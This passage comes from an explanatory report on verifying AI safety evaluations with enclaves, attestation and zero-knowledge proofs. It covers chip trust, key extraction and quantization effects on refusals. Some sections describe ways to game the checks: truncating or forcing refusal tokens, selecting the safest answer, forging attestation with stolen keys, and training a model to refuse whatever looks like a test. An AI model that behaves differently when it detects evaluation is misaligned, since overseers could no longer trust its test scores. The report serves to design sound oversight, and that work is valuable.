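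The paper's text describes an audit statement that covers the score, but its pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. Under the pseudocode, someone could attach a different score to a genuine statement. This needs fixing before an institute relies on the design.

The log would also make it harder for a developer hosting the test to hide bad results by blocking them. The enclave publishes its attestation report before it receives the model, so the log would show any audit that started but never finished. The institute could ask the developer to explain each one.

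### What the prototype achieved

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and replies to potentially toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on a GPU without an enclave.

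| | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but that ratio matches its $2.61 price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave's price is about 48 times the GPU's.

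Most of the slowdown came from the missing GPU. With the same number of processor cores, the model produced 2.04 tokens per second without the enclave and 1.84 inside it. At the enclave's speed, 1,000 biology answers of 500 tokens would take just over three days and cost $29. An institute could accept that for a test, but a company could not serve the public at that speed.

Newer hardware removes most of this problem. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) produced similar signed statements on an Intel processor with an H100 GPU. Producing the statements added less than 11% to the time common operations took in the same kind of enclave. The system also covers fine-tuning, so a verifier can trace an answer back to a modified model, and from there to the original.

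### Does a compressed copy speak for the original?

The preparation statement proves that the compressed model came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. *Attestable Audits* would still let a developer serve the full model based on the compressed model's score, treating the audit as "a valid approximation".

The prototype's accuracy figures don't show how good that approximation is, because the two runs also allowed different input lengths. In a separate comparison, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% and an 8-bit one 57.5%, counting only valid answers. The nearly identical toxicity rates in the table represent 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500. With 12 toxic answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 4.2%, so this test could easily miss a real difference.

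Larger comparisons have found real differences. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around refusals) fell from 45.0% at full precision to 34.8% at 4-bit. In another test, where Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change.

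The Llama result is more worrying for an institute that tests a compressed copy of a full-size product, because the score would make the product look safer than it is. The Qwen result matters when a developer tests the full model and releases a compressed one.

Kaya also made random changes of the same size to the weights, and on average these barely affected behaviour. Scaling the real rounding errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change Llama or Qwen. *Attestable Audits* used the same format when comparing levels of compression, which may be why it found so little change.

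Ordinary quality checks don't reveal the problem either. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 compressed versions of six models. In nine of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. One of the nine was a version of Llama-3.2-3B whose refusal rate fell by 23 points, whereas Kaya's version of that model had become more cautious. The Q4_K_M format did better than most, but one of the six versions that used it still failed the safety checks.

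Two other studies found similar problems. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% of its accuracy on medical questions, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that quantization to 3 bits led to new stereotyping on 6% to 21% of the test items that had shown no bias before quantization.

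Kaya's and Kadadekar's models had at most about 7 billion weights, so much larger models may respond differently. The institute should test the version that the public will use, which GPU enclaves now make possible for many models. If it has to test a compressed copy, it should give both versions the same public prompts and compare their overall rates. Comparing individual answers is less reliable, because even 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of Kaya's prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

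### One set of weights, several products

Two products can use identical weights and still treat dangerous requests differently. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A small group of approved organisations got Mythos 5, which lacked some of these safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

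A hash of the weights couldn't distinguish these products. Suppose the institute tests the bare weights and finds that the model helps on 4% of the 1,000 biology prompts. In the public product, a filter sends 950 of those prompts to an older model that helps on 1% of them. If the main model helps on 4% of the remaining 50, the public product helps on about 12 prompts, or 1.2%. Both scores are useful because 4% describes what someone could get by stealing the weights or bypassing the filter, and 1.2% describes what ordinary users can get.

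The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can also change behaviour without changing the weights. In *Attestable Audits*, the test supplies its own instructions, and the statement that accompanies each public answer has no separate entry for the product's instructions. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem if the developer stores the result as an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. The original weights file would keep the same hash even though the model behaved differently.

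The signed statement therefore needs to cover the whole product. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar signed record for public funding agencies, covering the model, scoring rubric, prompt template, input and output. For a chatbot, the statement should cover the weights, adapters, inference code, system prompt, filters, routing rules and any backup models. Hashing each item separately is better than combining them into one hash because it lets outsiders see which part has changed. The institute should also test the complete product, since a list of components doesn't show how well they work together.

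Some companies' policies would require changes to the design. *Attestable Audits* gives each user session a new enclave that keeps no data after the session ends, which conflicts with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

### Attested services that already exist

Companies already serve models from attested machines, mainly to protect users' privacy. Apple has done so since 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension, announced in June 2026, to Google's data centres and NVIDIA GPUs. Users' devices accept only software Apple has approved, and for the most sensitive components, at least two independent vendors must vouch for the software. But the system has no link to an outside safety score.

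In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) had to build their own way to send benchmark questions to Apple's service. They made more than 40,000 requests over about 20 hours. The model scored somewhat below Apple's published result on a standard knowledge test and stayed the same throughout their tests. Google had an outside auditor review the design of its own private AI service, and it plans to add more ways for outsiders to verify the service.

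Tinfoil's service comes closer to what an institute needs, because its attestation also covers the weights. Tinfoil (2026) puts a hash of the weights in the measured startup settings, and the operating system checks the file against that hash while loading it. This makes the model's first load about 80% slower on fast disks but doesn't slow its answers. The method also works for secret weights, because users can check that the file's hash matches that of the file the institute tested without seeing the weights themselves.

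Many attested services prove less than this. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) describes a check of a service sold as "private inference", which found that the service's attestation covered neither the model weights nor the software serving them. The system in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) attests a gateway that passes requests to a closed model. The gateway recorded the model name "gpt-5.5", but a name doesn't prove which weights produced the answer. The signed receipts in *AEX* (2026) have the same limit, since they show who vouched for an answer.

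The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* checks attested services every day. In a snapshot from about May 2026, only one of 22 listed models passed all the automated checks that applied to it, although some of the others were unavailable. The registry also reports that on May 5 a user's software detected that a service had supplied a Qwen model in response to a request for DeepSeek-V3.1, by comparing the model name in the attestation with the one requested. Attestation helps only if someone makes this comparison, so the developer's app should make it automatically for every user.

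A common format would make such checks easier. Tsyrulnikov's *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (2026) proposes one that links a model's identity to hashes of the prompt and answer, but it is an individual's draft and not an agreed standard. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes how to check a sample of answers against a published model hash without an enclave.

### Proof that a filter ran

An enclave can also show that a product used its safety filter. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a public filter program and a developer's private AI agent in the same enclave. The program handles all the agent's inputs and outputs, and the enclave signs a hash of each prompt and response. A user can then confirm that the response passed through the stated filter. In simulations, the check detected every change to the filter's code, the signed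 statement or the response. Running in the enclave made responses about 34% slower on average.

The signed statement doesn't show that the filter works. In the experiments, the filter model Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

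The prototype also left both AI models outside the enclave. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the filter program called Llama Guard the same way. The enclave could prove that its code had requested a safety check, but not which model weights had performed it. In the biology test, the institute should run the filter and main model together so that the score reflects the filter's mistakes. The enclave should measure both models.

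### When to test again

Developers change their systems too often for the institute to repeat its private test every time. Each run takes experts' time and leaks a little more about the test. If every software update invalidated the old score, developers would also have a reason to delay security patches.

It would make more sense to match the response to the risk:

| Change | Reasonable response |
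|---|---|
| More machines with the same hardware and software | Check their attestation |
| Security patch, new inference code or new system prompt | Compare the old and new products on public prompts |
| New weights, fine-tuning, an adapter or 4-bit compression | Repeat the private test |
| Weaker filter or a different backup model | Repeat the private test on the whole product |

Suppose the result changes on 100 of 1,000 prompts in the comparison on public prompts. If the update has no real effect, changes in the two directions should roughly cancel out, and the overall rate would move by less than about 2 percentage points 95% of the time. A larger shift should trigger the private test.

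Kadadekar proposes a first check that takes fewer resources and looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. Of 45 compressed versions, the check flagged all ten of the most concerning and rated 23 as low risk. But Kadadekar set the check's thresholds using the same 45 versions, so an institute would need to calibrate it on other models before relying on it.

Several small updates can add up to a large change even if each one passes. The institute should therefore compare every update with the version it originally tested, not with the previous update. It should also repeat the private test from time to time without waiting for a trigger, because a developer could tune its product to do well on the public prompts.

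## Checking results without trusted chips

With an enclave, the institute has to trust the company that made the chip. Two main methods avoid this. The developer can supply a mathematical proof that its model produced each answer, or a third party can repeat some of the work and compare the results. Either method can show which model answered, but neither protects both sides' secrets on its own.

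### Commit, prove and verify

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a given answer from a given prompt, without revealing the weights. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed using such proofs to verify test scores. The developer would run its secret model on public questions and publish a proof of the score. Users could later challenge the developer to prove it was serving the same weights. The researchers demonstrated this only on small models.

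For the biology test, the method has three steps:

1. Commit: Before seeing any prompts, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, this fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. Prove: The institute sends a prompt. The developer runs the model, records the intermediate results and computes a proof that each step followed correctly from the one before.
3. Verify: The institute runs a checking program on the commitment, prompt, answer and proof. It doesn't need the weights.

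In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer hashes the numbers each layer of the model passes to the next and proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work. The institute accepts the answer only if every layer's proof is valid and the commitment matches the one the developer announced.

Checking can be much faster than computing because a random test can expose a wrong result. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer says that $A$ times $B$ equals $C$:

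$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. A checker can catch the error without redoing the multiplication by picking random numbers, such as $r = (1, 10)$, and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. The results are (239, 543) and (239, 553), so $C$ is wrong. For matrices 8,000 numbers wide, this check takes about 2,700 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication. The check could miss an error if $r$ is unlucky, so real systems choose $r$ from a very large range.

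*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies similar random checks to a whole language model. The institute doesn't have the weights, so the developer does the calculations for each random challenge, and the commitment stops it from using different weights. A hash of the developer's earlier messages sets the challenges, so the developer can't choose convenient ones.

### What a proof costs

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for a real test of a large model. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a comparison by the IT company noze, cites a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues that reports 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, proving 250,000 tokens would take about 434 days on one core. The 1,000 biology answers, at 500 tokens each, would take 868 days.

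According to Solberg, zkLLM, a 2024 system, could prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Two other systems were tested on GPT-2, a much smaller model. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues kept the model's weights private, and Solberg puts their proving time at about 22 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve took about 104 seconds for just 16 tokens on the smallest GPT-2 model, using 32 processor threads.

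In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with university researchers and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses for it ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on AI development. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

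FlashProve is thousands of times faster. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that one H100 GPU can prove a batch of 24 requests in about 221 to 226 seconds. The biology test would need 42 batches, which would take about 2.6 hours. Each prompt and its answer would have to fit within 1,024 tokens, which rules out long tasks and models that reason at length before answering.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, so the institute would need just under five hours to check all 1,000 in turn. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, which is practical for an institute running one test but not for a company proving every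 public answer.

FlashProve's default proof checks only one token per request, according to Solberg. An optional mode checks every token, but by a looser rule than requiring the model's top choice. The 2.6-hour estimate assumes that this mode takes about as long as the default. The looser rule may let several answers pass, so a developer could generate a few and submit the safest. FlashProve also accepts an answer that the developer has cut short, so in a biology test the developer could stop a dangerous answer just before the useful part.

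Sable closes both gaps. Its proof covers every token, the stopping rule, and any random choices, which depend on a number the developer didn't pick. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, or 20 tests of 1,000 prompts, and recommends the current system for open models.

The start-up Attestable announced \$20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for AI. The company is more cautious in its technical post, quoted by noze, where it calls its speeds "alpha results". It lists as limits that a model can handle at most 16,000 tokens at once and that the system converts all matrix multiplications to integers. It reports proofs of at most 8 mebibytes that take less than a second to check. As of August 12, Attestable had not named its proof system or published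 anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurements.

| System | Model and hardware | Time for the biology answers | Main problem for the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, Lu and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, one processor core | 868 days | Speed |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick 400B, one H100 | 2.6 hours | The developer can cut answers short |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one Blackwell GPU | 2.1 hours | Repeated proofs leak the weights |
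| Attestable (company figures) | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | 1.8 hours | Outsiders can't inspect the security |

The Sable and Attestable times are based on each system's speed on a batch of four sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The models and hardware differ too much for readers to rank the systems from the table, but each of the three newest systems would need only a few hours for a test of this size.

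### Proving an integer copy

The three fast systems convert at least the matrix multiplications to whole-number arithmetic. AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds at each step. The proofs therefore cover a slightly different version of the model from the one most companies would serve.

In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. These results don't show whether the integer versions refuse the same requests as the originals, and Kadadekar found that compression can change refusals without reducing text quality. Unless the company also serves the integer version, the institute should compare both versions on public biology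 prompts.

### The developer still reads the prompts

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the institute, but the developer still sees the prompts because it needs them to run the model. The institute can keep the scoring code secret because it receives the answers and can grade them itself.

If the developer commits to a model's weights before receiving the prompts, it can't retrain that model after reading them. It could still train its next model on them, so the institute would need new prompts for every test.

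A proof also covers only the calculation it describes. If a filter outside the model rewrites the prompt first, the institute will notice, because the proof will be for a different prompt. But the proof will still pass if the developer has trained the committed weights to refuse anything that looks like a test.

The institute must trust the cryptography and the checking program, but not a chip maker. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs that their protocol is secure. They also built a slow reference checker alongside the fast one for everyday use, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match, so an expert still has to compare them.

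### Repeating a sample of the work

Recomputation needs no new mathematics. A third machine with the same weights reruns some of the prompts, and someone compares its answers with the developer's. If the machine rechecks each answer with probability $q$ and the developer has falsified $n$ answers, the chance of catching at least one is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a developer falsified 30 of the biology answers, rechecking a random 10% would catch it 96% of the time. With only 10 false answers, the chance would fall to 65%. The institute should choose the sample after receiving all the answers, so the developer can't behave honestly only on the prompts that will be rechecked.

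Song points out in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that this kind of checker needs the weights, the readable prompts and the seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). This is a weakness because whoever runs the third machine holds both sides' secrets. The machine's operator could run all 1,000 prompts in minutes, so sampling makes little sense for a small test. Sampling is more useful for checking a public service that answers millions of prompts a day, perhaps on a guarded machine inside the developer's own building.

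### Allowing for rounding

Two machines can run the same model correctly and still give different answers, because the order of additions affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs change the order of additions depending on their software and on how many requests they process together. Solberg notes that one changed token affects every token after it.

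One solution is to make every machine calculate in exactly the same way. Two machines can then run the same job, and if their results differ, a referee can search for the first step where they diverge and recompute only that step. For a job with a million steps, the search takes about 20 comparisons. This method, called refereed delegation, works if at least one machine is honest. But *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that every piece of software must support exact repetition, and that any update can break it. An institute could probably freeze the software for one test, but a company would find that much harder across all its data centres.

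Other methods accept small differences. With TOPLOC, the developer saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal signals as it answers. The checker runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and tests whether the signals are close enough to the fingerprint. The checker doesn't generate a new answer, so a rounding difference can't make its text diverge from the developer's.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check random parts of the calculation without giving the checker the whole model. The developer commits to a record of all the intermediate results, then reveals the parts that the checker picks. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model, while a full zero-knowledge proof of the same model took 388 seconds with zkLLM. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights.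 At roughly 1.7 megabytes per check, 1,000 checks could reveal more than a gigabyte of the model.

Song's design works with ordinary floating-point models and combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the weights hidden. It allows a set amount of rounding error for each small piece of the calculation. Every check starts from recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from one piece to the next. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. It is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof with a model of 0.6 billion weights.

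Song designed the method to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and its default settings allow just under half of the tokens in each answer to be false. A developer could cheat on a safety test with far fewer, by forcing the first five tokens of an answer to begin a refusal and letting the model generate the rest normally. In a 25-token refusal, 20% of the tokens would be false. Lowering the limit to 10% would catch that case, but it would raise the number of random checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. A longer refusal could still pass.

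### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would hide the prompts from the developer without the need for an enclave. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the developer could run its model on encrypted prompts and return encrypted answers that only the institute could read. Multi-party computation gets a similar result by splitting each secret number between machines. For example, if the secret is 12, one machine could hold 30 and another −18, and neither number alone reveals the secret.

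Both methods are still too slow for large models. At the speed that Duddu and He cite, the biology answers would take years. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) offers a more efficient protocol, but it is for models whose weights are public. Encryption alone also doesn't show which model the developer ran. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) argues that a method for private inference can also make it possible to check this with little computation, but the institute would still need a private method fast enough for a large model.

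### Choosing a method

| Method | Extra computing | Who can read the prompts | Who can read the weights | What the institute must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Usually a few percent for large models | Institute | Developer | The chip maker and the enclave's software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time with FlashProve | Institute and developer | Developer | The cryptography and the checking program |
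| Recomputing 10% of answers | About 10% | Institute, developer and third party | Developer and third party | The third party |
| Homomorphic encryption | Minutes per token | Institute | Developer | The cryptography, and the developer's choice of model |

An enclave is the best choice for the biology test today because it is the only practical method that hides both secrets. The developer could also generate zero-knowledge proofs inside the enclave. If someone then broke the chip's protection, the prompts might leak, but the developer still couldn't pass off another model's answers as coming from the committed weights.

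Proofs could also help link the tested model to the public one. FlashProve can prove an answer after the model has given it, so an institute could pick one in every 1,000 public answers and demand a proof. Each proof would cost 72 to 94 times as much as a normal answer, so this would add only 7% to 9% to the company's computing bill. For this to work, the company would have to serve the integer version of its model, and the proofs would have to handle much longer conversations. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

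## What has to be trusted, and how that trust can fail

If the two sides use an enclave for the biology test, the 4% score is only as reliable as several companies and a lot of software. The table lists what the two sides have to assume when they run the test on a cloud company's machine.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | What is lost if it is false | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip maker protects its keys and vouches only for real chips | Both sides | Prompts, weights and score, because someone could forge a report | Revocation, or a second test on another maker's chip |
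| The maker's closed firmware and circuits work as described | Both sides | Prompts, weights and score | Minimum firmware versions and open designs |
| The cloud operator doesn't physically attack the machine | Both sides | Prompts, weights and score | A neutral host and guarded premises |
| Whoever checks the attestation report is honest and up to date | Any side that leaves the check to someone else | Protection against a fake or outdated machine | Checking the report directly, with a fresh revocation list |
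| The software both sides approved has no serious flaws | Both sides | Either secret, even though the report is accurate | Reproducible builds and outside audits |
| The developer's hidden code runs the model faithfully | The institute and the public | The meaning of the score | Fewer redactions, and later inspection against a signed hash |
| Each side protects its own keys and accounts | Mainly that side | Its own secret, and control over what it approves | Keys kept in hardware, and two people for each approval |

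Better chips can't fix software that leaks data, hidden code written to deceive, or a stolen password. For example, if a thief takes over the account the institute uses to approve code, the enclave will accept the thief's approval as the institute's.

### What the chip maker could do

According to Asad and colleagues, users of AMD's enclaves have to trust that the company has put no backdoor in the chip, kept its root keys safe, written firmware without exploitable flaws and run an honest service for issuing certificates. Users no longer have to trust everyone else in the cloud, but they accept "concentrated trust in one" company.

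Gloria Z considers the keys the hardest part to accept. Anyone who can use a chip's private key, or certify a new one, can sign a report for any measurement without owning the chip. An ordinary computer with none of the chip's protections could then send the institute the measurement it expects.

Outsiders can't inspect the lowest-level firmware either. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, but note that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't install a special version to attack one victim. That restricts the cloud company more than the chip maker, because identical firmware could still contain a backdoor that only the chip maker knows how to use.

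NVIDIA's GPU protection is also proprietary. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025) describes its lack of transparency as a serious obstacle for security researchers trying to understand how it works. This is a problem even for an institute that doesn't suspect NVIDIA or Intel of anything, because it can't tell whether a chip maker has been careful.

### Does cheating take two companies?

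Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker "would have to collude" to read the data or fake the software, so using an enclave still requires trusting that they won't. The cloud company has the machine but not the keys inside the chip. The chip maker could forge a report, but it would need someone to redirect the institute's prompts, which go to the cloud company.

Suppose each company has a 5% chance of being willing to cheat, a figure invented for illustration. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both are willing is 0.25%. If the cloud company could cheat alone, the risk would be 5%, or 20 times higher, so the argument depends heavily on cheating requiring a second company.

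The two decisions may not be independent. A government with legal power over both companies could order them to cooperate, and a chip maker has commercial reasons to please a large cloud customer.

The argument also assumes that the chip has no flaws the cloud company could exploit by itself. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that a weakness in AMD's design could let a malicious cloud host read an enclave's memory and forge attestation reports. Other researchers found that a host could infer sensitive data from Intel's enclaves. Intel's reply, *TDXRay* (2026), says that software inside the enclave can prevent this if it follows Intel's security guidance. An institute would therefore have to check that the developer's model server follows this guidance, which is difficult when part of its code is secret.

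### When one company has three roles

In the 2026 trials, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that checked the attestation report. The collusion argument is much weaker in that arrangement, because a false approval by Google's checker of a machine running different software would not have needed Intel's help. NVIDIA's checking tools did not provide an independent check, since they were part of the software that Google was vouching for.

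The enclave still gave the evaluators some protection. Prompts sent to an ordinary server can end up in training data by accident, and Trask and colleagues wanted to prevent accidents as well as cheating. To read prompts sent to the enclave, someone at Google would have had to defeat its safeguards deliberately, probably with help from another part of the company. But if Google as a whole had decided to cheat, its concern for its reputation would have been the evaluators' main protection, just as if it had only promised not to keep their prompts.

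An institute can recover part of the collusion argument by getting the chip's own signed report and checking it against Intel's certificates. To cheat, Google would then need Intel's help, a flaw in the chip, or a signing key taken from a chip in its possession.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Taking a key is a realistic option. According to SC Media, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted keys from current Intel and AMD processors in 2025, and attestation keys obtained this way could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. The attacker needs physical access to a machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000, so cost wouldn't stop a company that already has the server in its building.

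Someone with a stolen key might be able to forge reports that pass every normal check. The research team demonstrated this with a program that used a genuine Intel key to produce fake reports. In the biology test, the institute's software could accept a forged report, encrypt the 1,000 prompts for the wrong machine and send them to the developer.

The chip makers don't treat physical attacks as defects in their products. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope for its enclaves. Intel (2025) took the same view of attacks on its attestation keys, citing a 2021 document in which it had already set that limit. Intel kept this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), after the researchers extended their work to its newer server processors.

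The makers sometimes go further than this policy requires. Intel says an optional setting on its newer processors adds protection against some physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that required physical access. AMD considered this flaw out of scope but released fixes for it in December 2025. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that a robust fix for the key-extraction attacks needs new hardware and that waiting for one isn't realistic.

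For now, customers have to assess the physical security of the building as well as the chip. Intel advises that they "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". Asad and colleagues point out that this is awkward in practice, because the same company usually runs the virtual machines and owns the building. Enclaves are designed to protect against that company as the operator of the virtual machines, but they rely on it as the owner of the building.

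### Evidence of where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and the software but not the machine's location. An attacker could run the agreed software on a machine at home, extract its key, and claim that the machine was in a well-guarded data centre. Several groups have proposed ways to detect this.

Proof of Cloud, a method by Rezabek and colleagues, requires the cloud company's signature in addition to the processor maker's. Many servers contain a separate security chip, called a trusted platform module, that records the software the machine started. The cloud company certifies this chip. The enclave's report and the module's record cover some of the same software, so a checker can compare them to confirm that both came from one physical machine. An attacker would then have to forge both signatures.

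The researchers built a prototype on Intel machines in Google's cloud. Their method doesn't yet work with AMD's enclaves, which measure software only at launch. It is also slower than some alternatives. Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds to get a signed record from the security module, though that hardly matters for a test that lasts minutes or hours.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor needs no second chip. It works in three steps:

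1. The organisation hosting the machine reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. The organisation issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. During the test, the institute checks the attestation report as usual and confirms that the identifier in it matches the certificate.

A stolen key from another machine doesn't help the attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the other machine's identifier. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker if it sells a machine or suspects tampering.

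Chip makers offer narrower versions. AMD can give a cloud company signing keys specific to that company, so a report shows which company hosts the machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner vouch for its machines, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes them as a response to physical attacks. The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of cloud hardware. According to Sakurai, the alliance's members may visit a site to confirm where a processor is, and a majority must approve each new entry.

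These methods help the institute only if it trusts the organisation that holds the machine. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company has no stake in its customers' work and would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking one of its own servers. That is plausible if the company has no interest in the score. But if the developer owns the cloud, Proof of Cloud would confirm that the machine is in a building where the developer could tamper with it.

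Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) made the same point about published lists of chip identifiers in an earlier paper, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. Users can see from the lists which company to trust, but they still rely on that company for physical protection. Sakurai also excludes attacks by the hosting organisation or anyone who tampers with a chip before it arrives.

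### Guards and revocation

If the institute can't trust the host, it can monitor the machine for tampering. *AViD Workshop 2026* discusses enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests seals, sensors and cameras for machines already in use. For a test lasting a few hours, the institute could seal the server beforehand, keep a camera on it and inspect the seals afterward.

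Guarding the machine only during the test is not enough, because someone could have extracted its key months earlier. The institute could require a new machine, bring it straight from the supplier and keep it under guard from then on. Some Intel systems allow the host to reset any stored information that an attacker could use to forge reports, and Sakurai suggests doing this when the machine's history is unknown.

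Revocation limits the damage after someone discovers a key theft. When the chip maker adds a certificate to its public revocation list, checkers should start rejecting reports signed with the corresponding key. Intel did this in November 2025 for the key behind the researchers' fake reports, and told everyone who checks Intel attestations to download a list updated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9. The checking tool that came with the researchers' program used an old saved copy of the list, so it would have kept accepting the fakes.

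An institute should therefore download a fresh list immediately before sending its prompts and record which chip it used. If the maker later revokes that chip's certificate, the institute will know which scores to recheck and which prompts may have leaked. Revocation can't make leaked prompts secret again, and it doesn't help if nobody notices the theft.

Firmware flaws need a similar process. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that everyone involved has to install the updated components before attestation can show that a machine has them. Gloria Z recommends treating machines with older versions as insecure as soon as a patch comes out. She also warns that checks like these tend to become less reliable as people neglect updates and ignore revocations. An institute that runs a few tests a year could easily make the same mistakes.

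### Testing on chips from several makers

The institute could run the test again on a chip from another manufacturer and check whether the scores match. A cheat would then have to defeat both chips to fake both results. But each extra machine also holds a copy of the prompts and the weights, and an attacker could steal them by defeating any one machine.

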